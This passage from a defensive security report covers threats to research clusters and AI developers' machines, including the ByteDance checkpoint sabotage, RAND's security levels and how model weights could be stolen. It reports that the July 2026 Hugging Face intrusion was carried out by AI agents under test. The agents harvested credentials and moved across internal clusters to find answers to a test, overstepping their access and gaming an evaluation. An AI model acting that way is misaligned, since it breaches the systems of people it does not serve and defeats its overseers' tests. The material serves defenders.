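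The intruders therefore seem to have moved between centres with users' keys and then gained administrator access by some other means. Davenport thinks they exploited a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix at the time, and says the details are still not public six years later. It is also unclear how the intruders got their first keys. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research-computing centres, could not establish this in the two incidents it analysed, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020).

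EGI's team concluded that the intruder in those incidents wanted to mine cryptocurrency, and some of the affected machines had mining software. Davenport and others doubted this and thought the mining might be camouflage. Bath found no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything. The mining explanation is reasonable, since a supercomputer offers a lot of free computing power. But EGI wasn't sure that even its own two incidents were connected, so there may have been more than one intruder and more than one motive.

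The centres' first remedy was to revoke the keys. The Flemish supercomputing centre (VSC) found nothing wrong on its own clusters, but it told users in *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) that it would revoke every public key they had uploaded before that date. This was sensible because, as Davenport points out, an administrator can't find out whether a user has protected the private key, or even which machine it is on.

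SSH certificates are a better long-term answer, and HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that British research-computing staff discussed them that month. A user logs in to a central service with a second factor and receives a certificate that the clusters accept for a few hours. An intruder who copies it can use it only until it expires. Until a centre offers certificates, users can have a separate passphrase-protected key for each cluster and keep private keys off shared machines.

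Some people follow that last piece of advice by forwarding their login. The private key stays on the laptop, and when the user connects from the first server to a second, the first server sends the request back to the laptop to be signed. But while the user is connected, anyone with administrator access to the first server, including an intruder, can send signing requests too. It is safer for the laptop to make its own encrypted connection to the second server through the first, because the first server then only relays traffic and cannot request signatures.

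### Home folders, scratch storage and common Python environments

Users can usually reach their home folder from every machine on a cluster. The same is true of their scratch storage, the large, fast, temporary space where people keep datasets and checkpoints. By default, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. If a colleague can't open a dataset the night before a deadline, the quickest solution is for its owner to open the folder to everyone, and few people remember to restrict access again afterwards.

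An intruder with any account on the cluster can copy the data and weights in a folder that all users can read. If all users can also change the folder's contents, the intruder can get code to run as someone else, for example by adding a few lines to a training script or swapping a checkpoint for a malicious pickle file. A home folder that others can change is worse, because it contains files that run whenever its owner logs in to any machine in the cluster.

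Shared Python environments create the same kind of trust, but people notice it less. A working installation of PyTorch with the right GPU libraries is large and tedious to set up, so one person in a group often builds an environment that everyone else uses. Anyone who can change that environment can run code as every user who starts Python from it. Installing a hijacked package there also affects the whole group. The remedy is to have a single account build the environment from a lock file and to make it read-only for everyone else. When the group needs a new package, that account can build a new version next to the old one, which also keeps packages from changing while a job is running.

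MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which runs clusters for defence and academic research, restricts how users can share their own files. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which users can pass files to one another only through approved project groups. Each group has a data steward, usually the project's leader, who decides who joins. Users can't change the permissions of their own top-level home folder, and a modified kernel stops them from opening a file to everyone on the machine. Support staff have a special tool for publishing datasets and models that everybody needs.

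Tampering is hard to detect afterwards. A cluster can easily hold a petabyte of data, and Guo and colleagues note that existing malware scanners are too slow for that much data and can interfere with running jobs. Clusters often don't back up user data, so if someone alters a group's checkpoints, the group may have no clean copies to compare them with.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of sabotage on a company's training machines involves someone who already had an account. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial models and services were unaffected. It later sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

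ByteDance dismissed the intern and sued, but its account of what the intern did is an allegation in a legal dispute. Reports in the Chinese media and online said the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called seriously exaggerated. The method is also known only from reports. The usual account is that malicious code in checkpoints ran when colleagues' jobs loaded them, and the PyTorch developer who cited the case as a reason for weights-only mode described it the same way.

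If that version is right, the attacker only needed permission to change files that other people's jobs would load, and didn't have to become administrator or break into anything. Such an attack might go unnoticed, because training runs fail or give disappointing results for many innocent reasons.

### Job dashboards that need no login

Many machine-learning tools include a web page where users monitor their jobs, and some of these pages also accept new jobs. If a page that accepts jobs doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it can run code with its owner's permissions, just as they could on an open notebook server.

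Ray, an open-source system for running Python programs across many machines, is the main example. Its developers designed it for use inside a trusted network, and for years its dashboard and job service had no login. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months taking over Ray servers exposed to the internet. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers mined cryptocurrency on exposed Ray clusters and used them to find and infect others.

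Anyscale, the company behind Ray, had disputed that the missing login was a flaw, because it had instructed users in the documentation to keep Ray off untrusted networks. This is a fair point about the software's design, but the warning was evidently not enough to protect users who put a server on the internet for convenience. A later version of Ray added an optional login token, which helps only users who upgrade and turn it on.

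Keeping a dashboard off the internet doesn't protect it from other people on the same cluster. If Ruth starts one on a compute machine, any colleague, or an intruder using a colleague's account, may be able to open it.

At Lincoln Laboratory, users reach notebooks and dashboards through a web portal that requires a login. The laboratory also wrote its own firewall for traffic inside the cluster, which checks which user owns the program at each end of a connection. It allows the connection if the same person owns both programs, or if the receiving program has been set to accept a project group. A colleague's program therefore can't open a researcher's dashboard even if the researcher forgot to protect it. An ordinary firewall decides by address and type of traffic, which is little use when researchers run programs they have just written.

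Users can also learn a lot about each other without connecting to anything. By default, everyone on a shared Linux machine can see the others' running programs and the full command that started each one, and careless users sometimes put a token in the command. Schedulers also tend to show users each other's job names and folders. Prout and colleagues hide both kinds of information. They found that this had already protected their systems when a flaw in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, was disclosed in 2020.

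GPUs can also leak data from one user to the next, because they don't clear their memory between jobs. Lincoln's scheduler clears it, using steps supplied by the manufacturer.

### Containers that come with administrator rights

Containers can protect an engineer's laptop from a stranger's code, but letting people start them on a shared server may undo the separation between users. Docker normally runs a background service with administrator rights, and anyone allowed to give it instructions can start a container with access to all the machine's files. Administrators of lab servers often give everyone this permission so that they can run GPU containers. Each user then effectively has administrator rights, even if they aren't listed as an administrator, which is easy to miss because Docker is working as intended.

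Large research clusters generally avoid this. *Survey of adaptive containerization architectures for HPC* (2023) concludes that containers on such clusters should start without any background service running as root. Lincoln uses Apptainer, which runs a container with the rights of the user who starts it. Lincoln's users have to build their containers on their own computers, where they have administrator rights. That protects the cluster's other users, but an intruder who has compromised a user's laptop can put malicious code into a container before it reaches the cluster. Prout and colleagues also complain that old containers pile up in home folders, full of outdated software, and nobody remembers why it was kept.

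Even a well-configured container relies on the software around it. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs, so nearly every shared GPU service needs it or something similar. In July 2025 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the machine it ran on. Wiz was mainly worried about cloud services that run several customers' containers on the same GPU server, where an attacker could rent space and then read or alter other customers' data and models. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and an official assessment in the GCVE (2025) entry recorded no known attacks.

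Another flaw in the same toolkit followed in July 2026, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives its severity as 8.5 out of 10. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, so an attacker could change it in between. The attacker could then run code, gain higher privileges and tamper with data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and offers no satisfactory workaround, so administrators have to install version 1.19.1.

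Such flaws are a problem for companies whose engineers trust each other, as well as for cloud providers with untrustworthy customers. Engineers run containers that strangers made, and an intruder with a stolen login can submit a container as easily as the engineer can. The remedy is to update the toolkit promptly and to keep jobs of very different value on separate machines, so that an escape from a student's experiment doesn't lead to the main training run.

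### An operating-system flaw that closed clusters

In April 2026 universities had to deal with Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux that let anyone with an ordinary account become administrator. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, and the flaw let users alter the in-memory copy of a file they had permission only to read. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, with help from AI-assisted analysis. The flaw had been in Linux since 2017. *Security Patches for "Copy Fail" and "Copy Fail 2 Dirtyfrag" Vulnerabilities*, from the Czech research grid MetaCentrum, explains that it also affected containers, because all the containers on a machine share that memory. MetaCentrum was dealing with a second flaw of the same type at the time.

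The dates in UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* show how little time cluster administrators had to respond. Linux's security team received a report of the vulnerability on 23 March, and a fix went into the main Linux source code on 1 April. The public announcement came on 29 April, and somebody published a working attack within 24 hours. On 30 April, the makers of Linux distributions, the versions people install, were still releasing the fix, according to Heidelberg University's *Security vulnerability in Linux* (2026).

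Heidelberg closed all the login machines of its Helix cluster, almost certainly because of this flaw, and reopened them on the afternoon of 30 April. The University of Michigan made emergency changes overnight and warned users that systems might restart. These precautions suggest that the administrators had little confidence that anything else would stop a user from gaining root, though they aren't evidence that anyone had attacked either university.

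UCLA's notice gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8, lower than the score for the 2026 flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit. An attacker first needs an account on the machine. This is a much smaller obstacle on a cluster with hundreds of users than on a web server, because the attacker only has to obtain one user's key or get one user to run a malicious package.

Clusters are also slow to update. Davenport says that emptying Balena of jobs could take a week or more, and that it normally got its updates once a year. He adds that the 2020 intruders seem to have used an unknown flaw, so prompt updates might not have stopped them. If a cluster can move jobs off a few machines at a time, administrators can update it in stages. They should start with the login machines, which the most users share.

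Lincoln also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has fixed yet by having its scheduler give each machine to one user at a time. Until that user's jobs finish, nobody else can run jobs on the machine or log in to it, so an intruder who becomes administrator there finds no other users' programs or memory to read. The intruder could still pose as other users to the shared storage if it relies on the machine to identify them.

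### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intrusion at the company in July 2026 began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on the machine processing it. The intruder then gained control of the machine itself, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to move into several internal clusters over a weekend.

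SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. The agents were fast and persistent, but their route would also have worked for a human intruder.

Hugging Face's first disclosure reported access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The security company Elastic, summarising a later timeline, says the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of solutions to security exercises in five datasets. The harm was therefore small compared with the access. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and a thief who reached the same clusters might have looked for something else.

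The initial weakness was specific to Hugging Face's software, and the company has closed it. Companies with similar pipelines can learn more from the later steps of the intrusion. A program that only had to read strangers' data ran on a machine where an intruder could obtain credentials for other systems. Hugging Face replaced the credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day, because an intruder may work through a weekend.

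### Do clusters have to be open?

Researchers sometimes reply that a cluster has to be open to be useful. They write new programs daily, share huge datasets with people at other institutions and need jobs to run for days without interruption. Security measures can also slow a cluster considerably. Prout and colleagues measured a slowdown of 15 to 40% from the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors.

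NIST accepts that some of its general security rules are hard to apply on clusters. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a draft that adapts those rules to clusters, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that keeping a list of permitted software may be impractical when users write their own. They also allow administrators to leave traffic inside the cluster unencrypted if encryption isn't practical, and to skip repeated logins that would interrupt long jobs. NIST published the final version, which adapts 60 rules, in May 2026, and its abstract lists protecting AI models as one of the purposes (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

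The draft requires a second factor when a user enters the cluster, but not when the same user then moves between its machines. This is a reasonable compromise. A second factor at every centre's entrance would have made the stolen keys of 2020 much less useful without slowing any jobs. But an intruder who gets in with a user's identity can go wherever that user can. The draft does require a second factor again for a change of identity, and it says that users should be able to reach only the compute machines the scheduler has assigned to them.

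There is a strong case for letting researchers run any program they like, but little reason to let them see each other's work, because they can run their programs without being able to read a stranger's folder. Prout and colleagues separated the users from one another. They had considered making users' code safer instead, but rejected the idea because there is far too much code and a new class of students arrives every autumn.

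Their approach has drawbacks. Some users find the approved project groups bureaucratic. Giving each machine to one user at a time can leave part of it idle, though the scheduler fills the gaps with that user's other jobs. Information can still leak in some ways, such as through the names of files in common temporary folders and through certain very fast connections between machines that bypass the firewall. The paper describes the laboratory's own system and gives no figures for lost computing time or prevented intrusions. It therefore shows that the approach is workable, but not how well it would suit a commercial AI lab.

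Fear of annoying users may also be exaggerated. When another centre suggested that Bath disable all SSH keys, Davenport noted that this would cause significant friction. The university then made everyone who had used Balena during the attack change their main password. Although this happened during a pandemic and just before online exams, Davenport had to deal with only one troubled user.

A lab with a single GPU server can give everyone a separate account, make home folders private, install updates every month and replace Docker with a container tool that doesn't need root, even though it can't maintain its own kernel or write a firewall. Members who work together can share a project folder that only they can open. None of this slows down training, but someone has to spend an afternoon setting it up and remember to remove people's accounts when they leave.

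## What intruders reached when AI companies' developer machines were compromised

An intruder on Ruth's laptop could get into private code, cloud storage and GPU servers, but might not use all of that access. Intrusions since late 2025 into employees' machines at OpenAI, Mistral and the music-generation company Suno give some idea of how far intruders go in practice.

### Reach, access and theft

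The reach of a compromise is everything the intruder can read, change or log in to from where they start. If someone takes over Ruth's laptop, the reach includes all of her team's cloud storage, because her key opens it, even if the intruder looks at only one folder there and copies a single file.

A company needs different evidence to establish what an intruder could have reached, what they did reach and what they took. It can work out what they could have reached from its records of who may open what, provided it knows about every key on the machine. It needs access logs to find out what the intruder opened, and records of outgoing data to find out what they took. A company that has "found no evidence" of theft may have thorough logs that rule it out, or it may have hardly any logs.

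The reliability of a breach account also depends on who gives it. The victim has the logs, but concerns about customers and legal liability may affect what it discloses. The attacker knows what they took but may exaggerate it to get a higher price. Outside investigators are usually more neutral, although the victim often hires them and decides which findings to publish.

### How the TanStack attack worked

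TanStack is a collection of free tools for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the March litellm release, published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains how the group did this in six minutes without stealing an npm token.

The day before, the attacker had proposed a change to one of TanStack's repositories. TanStack tested such proposals automatically, with settings that gave outsiders' code too many permissions. The tests and the release process shared a cache of files saved to speed up later builds, and the attacker's code left malicious files there. When the maintainers later accepted unrelated changes, the release process loaded those files, and the malware used the process's short-lived publishing permission.

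The malware ran during installation, collected cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials, then tried to publish infected versions of any packages the victim maintained. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that over 170 packages were compromised that day. Outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, and TanStack has acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

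TanStack has no particular connection to machine learning. OpenAI and Mistral did not say in their statements whether the affected employees train models, so both cases are evidence about developers at AI companies in general.

### Two devices at OpenAI

The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports unauthorised access to "a limited subset" of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. This could mean that the employees had access to only a few repositories, or that the intruder opened only a few of the many within reach.

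OpenAI was more definite about what the intruder took, confirming that a limited amount of credential material left the repositories and that no other information or code was affected. It found no evidence of harm to its production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had used the stolen credentials. SecurityWeek reports that the malware also took credentials from the devices. OpenAI's statement does not list those credentials, though the company did end the employees' sessions. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm but did not name it or include its findings.

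The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Operating systems use these to check that an app comes from the company it names, so a thief with the signing keys might have been able to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had tried, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It did not cancel the old Mac certificate immediately, because that could have stopped people from installing genuine apps. Instead, it worked to prevent new software signed with that certificate from passing notarization, Apple's automatic check of Mac software. Every Mac user of OpenAI's apps therefore needed to update because of an infection on two devices, even though the intruder apparently never touched a model.

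After the March attack on axios affected one of OpenAI's Mac certificates, the company began giving its devices new package settings, including a cooldown. The rollout was in phases and had not yet reached these two devices. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download, which is very plausible given how quickly outsiders spotted the bad versions.

### What Mistral confirmed

Mistral, a French AI company, also had its own packages spread the malware to other people. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), a worm published malicious versions of the packages that customers use to call Mistral's models, and a developer's device was involved. The nine malicious versions on npm did nothing, because they referred to a file that did not exist. The one on PyPI stole credentials when a program imported it, but only on Linux, so an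 engineer would have been safe running it on a Mac but not on a Linux GPU server. The malicious versions stayed up for roughly three hours on each index.

Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May and reported no impact on its infrastructure. The advisory does not mention stolen code, but an account using TeamPCP's name was offering about 450 of Mistral's repositories, totalling five gigabytes, for $25,000. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes the advertisement, which listed plausible repository names such as "mistral-finetune-internal" but included no samples or proof. The seller threatened to leak everything if nobody bought it within a week.

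Mistral confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that a system for managing its code had been compromised, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* and ForkLog's *A fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer, Mistral AI faced extortion* (2026). Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were not compromised.

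Mistral confirmed that intruders got into its code-management system and affected some non-core data. It did not confirm the number of repositories, their size or the seller's description of them. The statement and the advisory may both be true if Mistral doesn't count the code system as infrastructure, but someone who read only the advisory would have thought the incident was milder than it was.

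The advertised size is believable for source code, at about 11 megabytes per repository, but too small for a typical set of model weights. A fairly small language model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight.

OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, soon repeated the seller's claim as fact, stating that hackers stole 450 repositories containing source code and training data. Researchers who count incidents from such databases may be counting claims that sellers made in advertisements.

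### From one contributor's machine to GitHub

GitHub is not an AI laboratory, but many AI companies keep their code there. Its breach also began with TanStack. According to *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for building software, installed the packages for an outside project on the evening of 11 May. One of the packages was a malicious TanStack release published 77 minutes earlier.

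The project had a seven-day cooldown on new releases, which should have blocked the malicious one. But the project specified an old version of its installer, which did not support cooldowns and ignored the setting without warning. Within 74 seconds of running, the malware had used the contributor's GitHub token. Anyone who relies on a cooldown should check that their installer enforces it.

The intruder's activity in Nx's repositories went unnoticed for a week. On 18 May someone used the contributor's identity to publish a tampered version of Nx Console, an extension for VS Code. Nx required a second person's approval for its main releases but not for Nx Console. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release saw the routine notification email and removed the extension from Microsoft's marketplace 17 minutes after the upload. It stayed on a second marketplace for about 36 minutes.

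Microsoft counted 28 installs of the poisoned Nx Console extension, while Nx's records show about 6,000 activations. Automatic updates may account for part of the difference, but Nx has not been able to explain all of it. One of the affected machines belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) mentions a poisoned extension without naming it, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) and The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* identify it as Nx Console.

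GitHub detected the compromise the same day. The attacker claimed to have about 3,800 internal repositories, and GitHub considers this broadly consistent with its findings. Some of the repositories contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. GitHub started replacing its most important credentials that day, and on 26 May it announced that it was also replacing the key that signs updates for customers who run GitHub on their own servers.

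The intruder took far more from the GitHub employee's one device than OpenAI reports losing from two. The employee may have had access to more code, or the intruder may have worked faster or had more time. GitHub promised a fuller report, which could help explain the difference.

### Suno, and a later case at OpenAI

Suno was breached in November 2025, but the breach became public only in July 2026, when 404 Media published *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. The hacker, who is the only source for how the breach happened, said they had infected an employee with a worm and obtained credentials for GitHub and cloud services. Cyber Daily identifies the worm as Shai-Hulud, which the TanStack malware is named after.

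The evidence of what the hacker took is better, because reporters saw some of the material. The source code, apparently from 2023 and 2024, showed where Suno had collected its training data. One file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. This hacker therefore did get information about how an AI company trains its models, though it was probably somewhat out of date.

Suno called the incident limited in a statement included in Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, and said it mainly involved code no longer in use and no sensitive personal information. *Suno* (2026), from Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details are in stolen data, lists more than 55 million email addresses and tens of thousands of purchase records with names, physical addresses and partial card details. Suno may define "sensitive" narrowly, but it is hard to defend calling the incident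 limited.

In June 2026 outsiders reached OpenAI's code again, this time without compromising an employee's device. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how three researchers from the security company Hacktron exploited a flaw in OpenAI's user forum and a mistake in its login system. They reported the problem, then took over one employee's account to see how serious it was. The account gave them access to OpenAI's internal GitHub. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report.

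According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the code there included OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". This suggests that an intruder with an ordinary login at a leading AI company can reach valuable research, though it doesn't show that the two employees in May could open the same files. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* summarises a November Reuters investigation in which five sources described concerns about access to code, research documents and internal tools. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems.

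| Case | Way in | Access held | Reached | Taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | TanStack package on two devices | Two employees' access to code | Some internal repositories | Limited credentials | Victim: OpenAI |
| Mistral, May 2026 | TanStack attack, involving a developer's device | Enough to publish packages; otherwise unclear | Code-management system | Unconfirmed; the seller claimed about 450 repositories | Victim: Mistral AI and its press statement; attacker for the number |
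| GitHub, May 2026 | Nx Console extension on one device | Not public | Internal repositories | About 3,800 repositories | Attacker's number, which GitHub broadly accepts |
| Suno, November 2025 | Worm on an employee's machine | GitHub and cloud credentials | Source code and customer data | Older source code and 55 million email addresses | Attacker for the route; Have I Been Pwned for the addresses |
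| OpenAI, June 2026 | Flaws in a forum and login system | One employee's account | Internal GitHub | No reported theft | Outside researchers and press sources |

Nobody has reported stolen model weights in any of these cases. In October 2022, weights leaked from NovelAI, which offers AI writing and image generation, and people shared copies of its image models online. NovelAI said someone had breached its GitHub and other repositories, but it does not seem to have explained how, so the leak can't be counted as a compromise of a developer machine.

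### How far to trust a handful of self-reported cases

Five cases are too few to estimate how often an intruder who compromises a laptop reaches any particular target, and the cases are not independent. The OpenAI, Mistral and GitHub breaches of May 2026 all resulted from six minutes of malicious publishing on one evening. The malware was built to look for credentials, so its theft of credentials from OpenAI is weak evidence of what else was within reach.

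Early statements can also be wrong in good faith. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another TanStack victim, though the malware got in through its build machines. In its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company admits that it replaced the credentials it believed the malware had stolen but missed one. An intruder used it to copy all the company's repositories, starting on the afternoon of 14 May. Grafana's security team learned of this on 16 May, after the intruder had demanded a ransom.

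On 13 May, Grafana could honestly have reported that it had contained the attack. OpenAI published its statement that day, and Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral necessarily missed anything, but a statement from the first few days is weaker evidence than a review several weeks later. Grafana also let Mandiant search its logs independently, and Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

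Most of the public cases were also noticed quickly. The TanStack attacker broke some tests, the Nx attacker published an extension that triggered an email, and the Grafana attacker asked for money. Quieter thefts, which may be more serious, are probably under-represented. Minor incidents are under-represented too, because a company is unlikely to announce that malware ran on a laptop and found nothing useful.

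Companies also have more reason to disclose a breach when their customers need to act. OpenAI needed Mac users to update, Mistral needed people to remove bad packages and GitHub needed customers to install a new key. Suno decided that it did not have to notify customers individually, and its breach stayed out of public view for eight months. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) describes an earlier breach in which an intruder took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. The company told its staff and board, but the public learned of it from the New York Times the following year.

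If a thief copied model weights or research notes, customers would have nothing to update or replace. The company might not know about the theft, and if it did, it could keep it quiet unless the thief advertised the files or an employee spoke to a reporter.

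## Whether a compromised workstation can lead to model weights

The intrusions at OpenAI, Mistral and Suno led to no reported theft of model weights, but they can't settle whether a thief could manage one. It is more useful to work out what a thief would need. For the compromise of one researcher's workstation to end in stolen weights, four premises have to be true:

1. Outside code will at some time run on a researcher's machine.
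2. That machine has access to other systems.
3. The access extends to systems where an intruder can read the weights.
4. The intruder can copy the weights out before anyone stops it.

At any company with more than a handful of researchers, a malicious package is close to certain to reach at least one workstation, because so many installs fetch new packages within hours of release. Almost every workstation also gives access to other systems, because researchers need to log in to them to do their jobs.

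A company can prevent the theft by making any one of the four conditions false. The first two are hard to rule out, so most measures to protect weights target the last two.

### RAND's security levels

AI companies still refer to the framework in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including 14 senior people at leading AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These range from out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover, and include malicious packages, exposed credentials and forgotten copies of the weights on less secure machines.

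The researchers then defined five kinds of attacker and a security level to match each one.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Main rule for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Control access and log it |
| SL2 | A lone professional working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Ten experienced criminals working for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Let people use the weights only in ways that make copying hard |
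| SL4 | A hundred specialists working for a year with a state's help | Up to $10 million | Isolate the storage and limit its output in hardware |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists working for years with a leading state's best tools | Up to $1 billion | Cut the storage off from outside networks, except where customers use the model |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are therefore informed judgements. A company that meets SL3 has followed good advice, but no experiment has shown that doing so would stop a gang with $1 million.

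From SL2 upwards, RAND assumes that the weights are not on anybody's laptop, so an intruder who compromises a workstation must still reach them elsewhere. But SL2 lets researchers copy weights to other servers inside the company, and RAND did not design it to stop insiders, whom it considers one of the biggest risks at that level. This is a serious gap because an intruder on a researcher's workstation can do much of what the researcher can. RAND addresses insiders and such intruders together at SL3, since measures that stop a dishonest employee from copying the weights also stop someone who has taken over an honest employee's machine.

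### Who needs to read the weights

In one of RAND's examples, intruders got into the home computer of an employee at LastPass, which makes a password manager, through a media program that had gone without a security update for more than two years. Because the employee could open a corporate vault, the intruders were able to get its contents.

How much access people need to a model depends on their work. Evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, needs only the model's answers and sometimes the probability it gave to each word. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, has to change the weights, but a program can do that while the researcher sees only settings and scores. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers, is the hardest to do with limited access, because researchers inspect the numbers inside the model as it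 runs and keep inventing new ways to do so. Engineers who install a model on the servers that customers use have to copy the weights file but rarely need to look inside it.

Some program has to read the model weights, and their security depends on who chooses that program. If an engineer's account can open the folder that holds her team's checkpoints, an intruder with her SSH key can copy a checkpoint like any other file. Letting only her jobs read the folder adds very little protection, because she writes the code they run. An intruder using her account can submit a job that reads the weights and saves a copy in a folder her account can open. A malicious package inside one of her own jobs could do the same.

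If a separate service holds the weights and only takes in and returns text, the intruder can still use the model in Ruth's name, which could be harmful in itself, but doesn't get the weights file.

RAND suggests three designs for research that needs more than text. The first is a small set of approved functions. For fine-tuning, one function could run the model on the researcher's input and return the results of its last layer, and another could take the corrections the researcher calculated and pass them back through the model. The second design lets researchers run any code next to the weights but strictly limits how much data can come out. The third lets them do anything in a room whose computers have no outside connections, provided nobody carries a storage device in or out.

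Approved functions are harder to write safely than they look. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time can expose all of them, because an intruder can keep calling it. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply their own loss function, the formula that measures a model's error during training. Whoever writes the formula decides what number it returns, and that number could be part of the weights.

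In 2024 many ordinary workflows followed none of these designs. RAND noted that popular debugging and interpretability software gave its users full access to the weights. The leading companies may have changed a good deal since then, but a company that has never worked on the problem should assume that its researchers' accounts can read the weights.

Companies can also reduce the number of people with access. RAND suggests that at SL3, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code next to the weights with limited output, at most 50 should be able to use the isolated room, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some of its experts insisted that the total had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible.

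Letting fewer people copy the weights lowers the chance that a random infection reaches one of them. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff, 20 of whom can copy the weights, malware that lands on one laptop at random has a 2% chance of reaching one of the 20. If it lands on ten laptops, the chance of reaching at least one of the 20 is about 18%. These illustrative figures assume an intruder who doesn't choose targets. A fake recruiter who knows which staff have access would have much better odds, as would an intruder who can move between accounts inside the cluster.

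An intruder may not need any of the 20, because someone who can change the code that runs next to the weights can wait for an authorised person to run it. At SL3, RAND recommends requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code and using as little outside software in it as possible. The second rule conflicts with the way engineers normally work. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so many other packages. If an intruder hijacks one of those packages and someone installs it in the training environment, the intruder's code runs on a machine that already holds the weights, without the intruder having to compromise a workstation.

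The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that runs only approved code. Even an administrator of the machine could not then read the weights, so this would help against an intruder who had gained root on a GPU server. In mid-2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use on GPUs, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

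### How long a copy takes

An intruder who can read a large model's weights still has to get very large files out. The table uses an imaginary model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each. It compares an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second with an egress limit that lets 10 GB leave the system each day. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real company's model or network.

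| What the intruder copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | Under a cap of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | About 22 hours | 100 days |
| The same weights, stored less precisely at half a byte each | 500 GB | About 11 hours | 50 days |
| A tenth of the full size | 100 GB | Just over 2 hours | 10 days |
| Source code | 5 GB | Under 7 minutes | The same day |

The two middle rows are there because a thief may not need a perfect copy. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with weights stored at half a byte each. Many large models also consist of parts that handle different inputs, so the theft of even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were a tenth of their real size or less.

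A small model's size does not protect it from theft. If Ruth's speech model has 1.5 billion weights at two bytes each, it takes up 3 GB, which an intruder could copy in four minutes at 100 megabits a second. The cap would not delay the theft. RAND accepts that output limits would stop being practical if much smaller models became dangerous.

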